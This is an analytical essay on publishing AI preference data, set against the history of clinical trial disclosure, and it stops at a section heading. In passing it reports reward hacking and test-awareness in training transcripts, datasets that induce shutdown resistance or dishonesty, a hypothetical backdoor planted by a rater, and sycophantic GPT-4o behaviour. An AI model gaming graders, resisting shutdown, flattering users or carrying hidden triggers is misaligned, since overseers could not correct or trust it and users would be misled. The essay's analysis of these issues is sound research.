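# Should AI developers publish the preference data that shapes model values? Lessons from clinical trial data sharing

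## What preference data and clinical trial data contain

Preference data record which of two or more AI answers a human or machine judge rated best. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use them in post-training, the stage that turns a model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant. The judgments affect behaviour such as how long the assistant's answers are, which requests it refuses, and how it handles questions on which people's values differ. Most leading developers keep these records private.

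Drug companies once withheld the records of their clinical trials. They objected to disclosure for reasons similar to those AI developers give today, but lawmakers and regulators required it in stages. How far that history applies to AI depends first on how similar preference data and clinical trial data are.

### Making a preference record

A record starts with a prompt, the text a user types. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected its records for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have changed their methods since, but the account still covers most parts of a record. The prompts came mainly from customers trying earlier versions of the model, and the raters wrote some. For each prompt, a model produced four to nine answers, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. A ranking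 of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair becomes a record with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They had to pass a screening test that partly measured their agreement with OpenAI's own researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

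Raters worked from annotator guidelines, the written instructions on what counts as a better answer. OpenAI's guidelines defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", gave examples of each, and explained what to do when the three conflict. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore give a pair of answers opposite labels at the two stages if one answer was more useful and the other safer. The excerpt from the guidelines that Ouyang and colleagues printed comes from the final evaluations.

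An AI model can take the rater's place. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the judge model receives the prompt, two answers marked A and B, and a set of written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Early versions compared the probabilities the judge model gave to the letters A and B, but judges now more often write out their reasoning before choosing. The principles serve the same purpose as annotator guidelines, and the judge model's name and version are the closest equivalent to a rater's identity. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. One known bias is that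 models favour their own answers. Nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

Some preference records are made without anyone comparing the answers. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models, took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one in the same family, on the theory that the gap in quality is what matters. The labels in such a dataset show only which model wrote each answer. Developers also train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. An AI judge scores each answer separately against these criteria. Rubric scores are not strictly preference pairs, but they serve much the same purpose.

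### From records to a changed model

The older route goes through a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and fitting it with a new final layer that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

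$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their scores. Suppose the reward model scores the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.4. Since $e^{1.2}$ is about 3.32 and $e^{0.4}$ is about 1.49, the scores imply a chance of $3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49)$, or about 69%, that a rater prefers the first answer. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 0.8, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result.

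Training works in the other direction, using known choices to estimate unknown scores. For each record, the developer computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the reward model to reduce that loss. If the rater chose the first answer in the example, the loss is 0.37. If the rater chose the second, the loss is 1.17 and the adjustment to the scores is more than twice as strong. After many thousands of records, the scores roughly predict what raters like. InstructGPT's reward model predicted choices correctly about 72% of the time for raters whose labels were used in training and about 70% of the time for others. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater would have.

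The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, keeps the assistant close to the model it started from, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels, so the choices of a few dozen people shaped answers that none of them read.

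Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the penalised objective. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r$ the reward, the best possible assistant $\pi$ gives each answer the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

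where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of $\pi(y \mid x)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, that is, how many times likelier the answer is under the assistant than under the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in the assistant's own probabilities, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

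$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start of training, the assistant and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair is at 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair reaches the earlier example's 69% when the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3,000. Slight shifts in the probability of each small piece of text are enough to produce this growth, because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of such pieces.

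Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters and found that it performed as well as or better than reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that later comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead, but developers still use DPO widely because it is simple. As a side effect, DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer, though it lowers the rejected one more. Some researchers think the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither answer. If so, the preference pairs would be an incomplete guide to what the finished model writes.

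### What the label leaves out

In an invented example, a user asks whether to confront a colleague who took credit for her work. One answer lists four ways to raise the matter, the other advises waiting and asks two questions first, and a rater picks the second. The training record contains the prompt, both answers and the choice. The rater may have liked the caution, the questions, the tone or the shorter length, but the record doesn't include the reason. "Chosen" also doesn't mean correct, since the label would be the same if both answers were bad.

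Preference data also often omits how strongly raters preferred an answer. Raters often record this. In Anthropic's early work, they used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The reward model's scores don't recover the strength of each preference, because they are estimates pooled over many records. A single record doesn't contain a percentage such as 69%. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so they don't show whether a panel of raters would have agreed.

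A dataset can keep more detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia with just over 40,000 samples. Three to five people judged each sample on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better) and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. To produce the final label, Wang and colleagues averaged the three scores that agreed most and rounded the result. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the last two scores are dropped, the rest average −1.67, and the label becomes −2, "Response 1 is better", although two of the five raters preferred the second answer. The team discarded samples where even the closest three scores lay more than two points apart. They acknowledge that this filtering partly explains the high agreement they report.

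The rater's employer may also affect the scores. Scale AI supplied the raters for the English-language and coding parts of that dataset, where scores cluster around −2 and +2. A company called Translated handled the multilingual part, where scores cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms train raters to judge with different degrees of firmness, but easier prompts could also explain the difference.

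The plain label also does not record who made the choice. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, pointed out that developers sometimes recalibrate labels across raters and do not always document how. They also asked whether disagreement between raters should count as noise or as information. Recording only a chosen and a rejected response treats that disagreement as noise.

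### The layers a developer could disclose

"Publishing the preference data" can mean several different things, and a developer could do some without the others.

The least a developer can publish is a statement that preference data exist, what they were used for, and whether people or AI models supplied the judgments. The next level is summary statistics, such as the number of pairs, their languages and subjects, and how much the raters agreed. Annotator guidelines are a separate layer because they contain no user prompts or rater choices. When an AI model does the judging, the equivalents are the principles or rubrics and the exact instructions given to the model. Guidelines also change during a project, as OpenAI's did, so one version may not apply to all the labels.

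Rater demographics describe who did the judging. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) included an early voluntary survey of raters. The 21 who responded came from a range of ethnic groups and nationalities, but skewed white and American. In the InstructGPT survey, 19 people responded. About three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Both surveys were anonymous, which protects the raters but prevents anyone from linking types of rater to types of choice. Wang and colleagues describe a more recent effort with over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions.

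The next layer is the individual pairs, which may come with the raters' reasons, the strength of each preference and a code number for each rater. A few developers have published such datasets. The last layer is the reward model. Releasing it would let outsiders score any text, including text no rater saw, without revealing any prompts or choices. Lambert and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers had rarely released their reward models. A developer that uses DPO has no separate reward model to release, but anyone with both the finished model and the starting model could calculate the implied rewards from the formula above.

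### The layers of trial data

A clinical trial also produces records at several levels of detail. In *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, Zarin and Tse (2016), of the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, treat patient-level data as one part of a three-level reporting system.

The outermost layer is registration, a public entry that a trial's organisers make before they enrol patients. *Ten (not so) simple rules for clinical trial data-sharing* says that registration makes the main elements of the protocol, and later changes to them, traceable. The summary results follow after the trial and give the main outcomes in a standard table on a public registry. The guide treats both steps as basic requirements that should be met before any patients' records are shared.

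The clinical study report, a company's full account of one trial for a regulator, is much more detailed and often thousands of pages long. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes these reports, after redaction, for medicines it assesses. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, three appendices go with them: the protocol, a sample of the form on which doctors record each patient's information, and the documentation of the statistical methods.

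The bottom layer is the individual participant data, the records for each patient from which others can recalculate the results. A table of numbers is of little use alone, so sharing usually includes supporting material. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on trial protocols, lists the de-identified records, a data dictionary that defines each field, and the code for the planned analyses. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, its companion on reporting, adds that for most randomised trials nobody shares this layer. Zarin and Tse sort participant data into types by how much detail they preserve, and each type has its own possible benefits and harms. This layer can overlap with the one above, since a study report can also contain details of individual patients.

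### Which layers correspond

| Trial data | Nearest layer of preference data | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Statement that the data exist | Weak |
| Protocol, blank patient form, analysis plan | Annotator guidelines, rating screen, filtering rules | Close |
| Summary results | Summary statistics | Weak |
| Clinical study report | Technical paper on the dataset, where there is one | Partial |
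| Patients' characteristics | Rater demographics | Partial |
| Individual participant data | Individual pairs | Close in detail, different in subject |
| None | Reward model | None |

Preference data and clinical trial data are most alike in the instructions for producing them. A trial protocol and a set of annotator guidelines both define in advance what counts as a good outcome, both are amended over time, and neither needs to contain personal information. OpenAI has also published screenshots of its rating screen, the equivalent of a trial's blank form for recording patient data.

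Trial registration is only loosely comparable to a developer's statement that it used preference data. Registration is valuable because the organisers commit to a main outcome before they know the results, whereas a developer usually makes its statement after using the data and commits to nothing by making it. A trial's summary results show whether the drug worked, but counts of preference pairs and agreement rates describe only an input to post-training. The result of post-training is the finished model's behaviour, which developers measure and report separately.

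Individual preference pairs resemble individual participant data in their level of detail, and both allow reanalysis, meaning a fresh calculation from the underlying records. But the people involved have different roles. A trial measures patients, and each patient's age, sex and outcome are in one record. A preference record measures answers and involves up to two people, the user who wrote the prompt and the rater who judged the answers. The rater is more like the doctor who assesses a patient's recovery than like the patient.

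Outsiders can also recalculate less from preference data than from trial data. An outsider with a trial's participant data and code can reproduce its published results. Preference pairs allow an outsider to train a reward model of the same kind, but Ouyang and colleagues note that the finished assistant's behaviour also depends on the underlying model and the training method. The reward model has no real counterpart in a trial. The closest is the fitted statistical model, which is normally just a few numbers printed in the study report.

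Finally, a trial produces one dataset, whereas developers collect preference data in repeated rounds. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, that developers collect new labels on the answers of each new version of the model, and that Meta went through 14 such rounds for Llama 2. Much of the data developers buy is never used to train the final model, so a published set of pairs would need to indicate which ones the developer trained on and at what stage.

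## Why outsiders might need the data as well as the model

Anyone can question a released AI model, and many researchers do. Advocates of publishing preference data argue that this shows what a model does but not why. They also want to know whose judgments an assistant with hundreds of millions of users reflects, and whether its training matched the values its developer says it aims for. Answering these questions requires different parts of the training record, and the preference pairs are not always the most useful part.

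### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours in closed models and in one model whose training data are public. Their search tool, SURF, starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It generates prompts, has an AI judge score the answers, and then writes more prompts that share features with the worst cases. SURF needs no access to training data, and it found misplaced behaviour in every model the team tried. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the wording had triggered a habit of contradiction, but testing alone could not show where the habit came from.

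To look for causes, the team studied Tülu 3, a model for which the research institute Ai2 has released all the training data. A second tool, TURF, uses a language model to label every training prompt and answer with short descriptions. Given a bad answer, it finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts which kinds of prompt came with them. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a user had merely phrased a request in elaborate language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary in the training prompts, which accompanied 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

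Such a link is only a correlation, so the researchers also retrained models on altered data. About 250 training examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventors, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the team removed those examples, or added others that confirmed true claims, the retrained models denied true claims less often. Outsiders could not run that experiment on a closed model without the developer's help.

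All of these examples come from fine-tuning data, the sample answers a model learns to imitate, not from preference pairs. Murray and colleagues found that the patterns often persisted through the later stages of training, so preference pairs alone would not have explained them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes how researchers have also searched public preference datasets for unwanted lessons.

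People who read a dataset may still not see what it teaches a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 datasets, built by automated search, that look like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, for example by making it resist shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a selection of 64 datasets identified a side effect in 63% of trials, when guessing would have scored 50%. A leading AI model scored 86% on the same set. The search selected for datasets that would surprise readers, so side effects may be easier to spot in ordinary data. But the 50% baseline suggests that the readers were choosing between suggested answers, which is easier than naming an effect nobody has thought of.

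Preference pairs can also teach a model traits that are hard to notice in any single pair. Ye and colleagues list 21 datasets that other researchers had made by selecting pairs from an existing collection. Each pair leaned slightly towards some trait, such as a liking for a particular animal, and a model trained on all the selected pairs acquired that trait.

They also cite Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. After releasing it, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, and changed the training of Opus 4.8 in response. Outsiders could observe the dishonesty, but only Anthropic could connect it to the dataset. Yet Anthropic had the dataset all along and did not foresee the effect. Training data seem more useful for explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed than for predicting one.

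### Testing the finished model instead

Developers can argue that outsiders should judge the model itself rather than the preference data used to train it. Repeating a drug trial requires recruiting new patients and waiting for their outcomes, so the records of the first trial may be the only evidence available. By contrast, outsiders can run new experiments on a released model at any time and at little cost.

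SURF's own results support this objection. To test whether the failures it found were flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. The failures typically recurred in tens of per cent of the answers. This is solid evidence about behaviour, and the researchers obtained it for closed models without seeing any of the models' training data.

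However, testers mainly find the faults they look for. The main comparison covered five kinds of failure: unneeded code, unneeded mathematics, analysis that ignored a user's distress, wrongful contradiction and wrongful refusal. Testers would have found a fault outside these categories only by luck. The search also used Tülu 3's published training data for prompt ideas, so one developer's openness helped expose faults in other developers' closed models.

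Training records can also contain warnings that tests of a model's behaviour miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training but saw no matching rise in bad behaviour, so an outside tester would probably have found little. The model also sometimes reasoned that it might be in a test, which makes good test results harder to interpret. Few disclosure proposals cover these transcripts, which are records of the model's own work rather than preference pairs.

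The objection still has force, because testing a model measures the outcome people care about, while the training data are only indirect evidence of it. In medicine, the participant data record the outcome itself, so the case for publishing them is stronger on this point.

### Whose judgments the model reflects

A few dozen contractors supplied the judgments that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cited research showing that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after this kind of training. The cause was unclear, but one possibility was that OpenAI had chosen raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

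Casper and colleagues also warned that a reward model can capture the majority's preferences and suppress those of minorities as noise. They thought a single malicious rater might plant a hidden behaviour by favouring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appeared, but were unsure how feasible this was.

To find out whether one group of raters pulled the model in a particular direction, an outsider needs data that links raters' choices to their groups, not just a table of their ages and nationalities. It also helps if several raters judged the same pairs of responses, because otherwise a difference between groups may only reflect the different questions they saw.

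The 2023 paper includes an early list of what developers should disclose to the public, to auditors or to both. Its eleven items include:

- how the developer selected and trained its raters, and how it chose the examples they judged;
- what form the ratings took, and how far raters agreed;
- how the reward model handled disagreement, and how it performed in tests;
- the results of tests and audits of the finished system, and plans for correcting failures.

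The list does not include the preference pairs themselves. In drug trial terms, it is closer to the protocol and the statistical plan than to the patients' records. Casper and colleagues thought developers could describe most safety measures without giving away details that others could copy, and they suggested disclosing the rest privately to auditors. The US Federal Trade Commission had already asked OpenAI similar questions, but only in response to problems with ChatGPT.

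### What a specification leaves open

Many developers have already published their intentions in a behaviour specification, a statement of how they want their model to act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. A specification is far easier to read than a large set of preference pairs, and it helps outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice. A developer could reasonably argue that people who want to know a model's intended values should read the specification.

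A specification does not show what a model learned from the data. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) gives a small example of how far labels can depart from written rules. The researchers started with 481 pairs of answers that already had preference labels. They used rules to give each answer a verdict, such as helpful compliance or unjustified refusal, and then preferred the answer with the better verdict. This produced a clear preference for 465 pairs, and 65 of those preferences (14%) were the opposite of the original label.

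A reversed label doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because the rules depend on an AI model's reading of each prompt. When the researchers substituted another model's readings, 46 of the 465 labels flipped. But no one could detect disagreement on this scale with only the rules or only the pairs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's specification for its models, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company rolled out a markedly sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

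OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The model is trained on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weights of these signals help determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data.

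Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, yet OpenAI had described such ratings as a way to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec.

OpenAI's own tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

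Publishing the ratings would have been awkward, because the rated answers come from private conversations, and of limited use, because a thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two. Simply announcing that user ratings had become a reward signal, with some indication of their weight, might have helped more. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier about sycophancy and about feedback that companies gather cheaply from users, so the announcement would have given outsiders good reason to test for flattery on the first day. OpenAI later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes.

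With access to the ratings, researchers could have measured afterwards how often users rewarded agreement. This would have let them check part of OpenAI's explanation, which the company called an "early assessment" and supported with no figures. The ratings alone would not have confirmed that several changes combined to cause the problem, because testing that would mean retraining the model with and without each change. Disclosure would not have saved much time either, since people noticed the behaviour by using the model and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

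### Meta's leaked standards

The other prominent case from 2025 concerns Meta's instructions to the staff and contractors who built and trained its AI products. In August, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out which chatbot behaviours they should treat as acceptable. Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist.

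These standards served much the same purpose as annotator guidelines. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, said that contract workers who trained the models consulted the standards to decide whether an answer was acceptable. An answer was acceptable if it was not bad enough for Meta to adjust the model, even if it was not ideal.

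Before the leak, journalists had shown that Meta's chatbots would flirt with teenagers, but an observer might have thought this was an accident of training. The leaked document showed that staff had given written permission for such conversations with children. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found it understandable that Meta had kept the document confidential, but called such texts "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave.

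Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the passages about children were erroneous. The company revised the standards after outside scrutiny, though accounts of the timing differ slightly. Senator Markey's office wrote that Meta revised them only when Reuters made them public, while Meta said it did so slightly earlier, after the reporter's questions.

A duty to publish guidelines would have revealed these passages without a leak. It might also have prevented them, since staff are less likely to approve a sentence they know the public will read. Meta would not have had to release any user conversations or preference pairs. But the guidelines could not show how raters applied the rules, which a sample of pairs would help to show, or how often the chatbots behaved this way in practice, which would take testing to find out. Meta acknowledged that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

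Publication would also give a company a reason to write its guidelines vaguely and keep the hard cases in a separate file. After the leak, US senator Josh Hawley made a demand broad enough to guard against this. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he asked for every draft and final version of the standards, as well as enforcement playbooks, refusal policies and "evaluator guidelines".

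### Values that come from other data

Publishing preference pairs would achieve less if a model gets most of its values from elsewhere. Developers also train on written principles, AI feedback and rubrics. Anthropic says the post-training of Opus 4.8 aimed to align the model's behaviour with its constitution. Human workers still contributed through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but the company gives no figure for how much their choices influenced the model.

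An AI judge comparing two answers still produces preference data, which partly answers this objection. With an AI judge, however, the principles and the judge's instructions could explain more than the many labels that follow from them, and may fit on a few pages. The 2023 list from Casper and colleagues includes neither, because it was designed around human raters.

Some training methods, such as scoring answers against rubrics, produce no preference pairs. Murray and colleagues traced faults in Tülu 3 to sample answers. A disclosure rule that covered only human preference pairs would miss both kinds of data, and developers could avoid it by changing their methods.

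This objection is stronger than the appeals to testing and to specifications, at least against a narrow demand for preference pairs. It suggests broader disclosure rather than secrecy, with a rule that covers whatever determines which answers training encourages, including principles, rubrics, sample answers and the weights of the different reward signals. The sycophancy episode supports the same conclusion, because the crucial fact was a change in the mix of reward signals.

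### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

Even a well-chosen disclosure may change nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest general case for this. It examines rules on all kinds of AI training data, focusing mainly on privacy and copyright, and identifies three "disclosure fallacies", or gaps between what policymakers expect and what happens.

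The *specification gap* is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and what the information it requires can show. Existing rules mostly require descriptions of datasets, but an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data are representative. Even the whole dataset may not show whether the model is biased, because a developer can give minority views extra weight during training. A representative dataset is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

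Disclosure rules for preference data could repeat this mistake. A rule meant to reveal whose values a model reflects could end up requiring a table of raters' nationalities, which would not answer that question. A rule meant to help researchers find the causes of a model's behaviour would need to cover the training examples themselves, probably including some beyond the preference pairs.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what a rule requires companies to disclose and what they actually disclose. Shen and colleagues use American nutrition labels as their example because advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a precedent to follow. Random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped such checks. A laboratory can at least measure what is in food, whereas an outsider checking published training data has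 to establish that the developer used it and left nothing out. Statistical tests can help show that the data was used, for instance by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the published text and to similar unpublished text. Omissions are much harder to detect, because the outsider has to guess what is missing.

Developers never use many of the preference labels they buy, so they could easily publish an unrepresentative selection. They may also have a financial motive to do so. Shen and colleagues point out that honest disclosure can expose a company to copyright or privacy lawsuits, which may cost it far more than the penalty for disclosing too little.

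The *impact gap* remains even when the information is sufficient and accurate. The people it is meant for may not understand it, as with the 50 different disclosure forms that American home buyers face. Companies may also comply with a rule's wording without serving its purpose. When US law began to require labels for sesame, a common allergen, companies listed it as an ingredient in more foods, because over-reporting it was less risky than omitting it.

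Disclosure also works poorly when customers have no alternative. Most developers first train their models on as much of the internet as they can collect, so a person who objects to that practice has few other developers to choose from. This part of the argument is weaker for preference data because, as Shen and colleagues themselves note, companies differ more in the data they use for safety and preferences, and a user who disliked one developer's choices might prefer another's.

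Their remedy for information overload is to design disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can interpret them for everyone else. The Meta leak worked in roughly this way. A reporter read a 200-page rulebook that few parents would have read. The reporter's questions led Meta to remove the passages on romantic conversations with children, and the published story led senators to demand explanations. But according to Global News, Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check what the new rules allowed.

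## How disclosure of trial data became compulsory

Trial sponsors (the companies, universities and other bodies responsible for trials) were required to disclose more in stages over about 25 years. The first rules required them to disclose only that a trial existed. Later rules added its summary results and then its clinical study report. Legislators, prosecutors, journal editors and regulators each had their own way of making sponsors comply. Some of these methods could also work on AI developers, but the rules that made the fullest documents public depended on regulators already holding them.

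### Registration, 1997 to 2005

The US Congress first made registration compulsory for some trials in 1997, when it passed the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act. The act required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to set up a public registry of trials testing whether experimental drugs worked against serious or life-threatening diseases. AIDS activists had campaigned for such lists because patients wanted to find trials they could join. According to *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting* (Sheehan, 2008), sponsors had 21 days after a protocol was approved to submit their information.

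NIH opened the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in February 2000. The law covered company trials as well as publicly funded ones but set no penalty for failing to register them. At first the registry held mainly NIH-funded studies, according to *History, Policies, and Laws*, a timeline from the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry.

Pressure to disclose trial results grew after June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine. He alleged that the company had run at least five trials of the drug in children and teenagers, published only one (Study 329), and hidden evidence that the drug did not work in this group and might increase suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online.

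Spitzer had no disclosure law to enforce, so he relied on New York's general law against fraud. FDLI Update (2009), a food and drug law magazine, reported that other states reached similar settlements, including one with Pfizer over the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex. In 2005 Maine passed a law requiring companies to register trials and disclose results for drugs marketed in the state, then repealed it in 2011 after federal law had superseded it. Prosecutors could try using fraud law against an AI developer, but they would need evidence that the company had misled its customers, and a settlement would bind only that company.

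The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, then announced in 2004 that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From July 2005, sponsors had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered every type of trial and "dramatically increased" registrations, according to Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials* (2019). Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

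Sponsors cared about the editors' penalty. A company that wanted doctors to see a good result in a leading journal now had to register the trial before it knew the result, so it could no longer register only its successes. But the journals required only registration, and a sponsor with no interest in publishing could ignore them. That exception would be large in AI, because developers announce new models in their own reports and don't need a journal's approval.

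### The 2007 results law

Outsiders could learn from registration that a trial had taken place, but not what it had found. Two more drug scares added to the pressure to publish results. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart risks. In May 2007, two researchers linked GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, using the register the company had set up under its settlement.

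Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) in September 2007. The law expanded registration requirements and required sponsors to post summary results, including harms, on ClinicalTrials.gov. The results database opened in September 2008, and reporting harms became compulsory a year later. Results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome.

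The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, enforces the law. A sponsor that does not report risks a public notice of noncompliance, the loss of federal grants and a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. If the sponsor has not corrected the violation within 30 days of a notice, it can be fined up to a further $10,000 a day.

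Congress left several questions for officials to settle by regulation, which took almost a decade. The final rule of 2016 extended results reporting to products that FDA had not approved. It also made sponsors submit the protocol and the statistical analysis plan with their results. Officials considered requiring narrative summaries too, but left them out because they worried that sponsors would use them for promotion. The rule took effect on 18 January 2017, and sponsors had to comply from 18 April, according to *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, a page on the registry's website. The first results under the new rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after Congress acted.

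In February 2020, a federal court extended the disclosure duty to trials from 2007 to 2017 that officials had treated as exempt, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

The law still doesn't cover most research. It leaves out the earliest safety trials, small feasibility studies of devices, and studies that only observe patients. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), written by a former FDA commissioner and FDA officials, estimates that the law covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. The study of British universities found that, in October 2020, 1,468 trials run by 30 universities had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov although they had finished more than 13 months earlier. Only four of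 those trials fell under the US law.

Sponsors can also delay reporting their results. A company testing a new product, or a new use for an existing one, can postpone them, generally by up to two years, if it certifies that it is seeking approval. Other sponsors can request an extension for good cause.

### Compliance and fines

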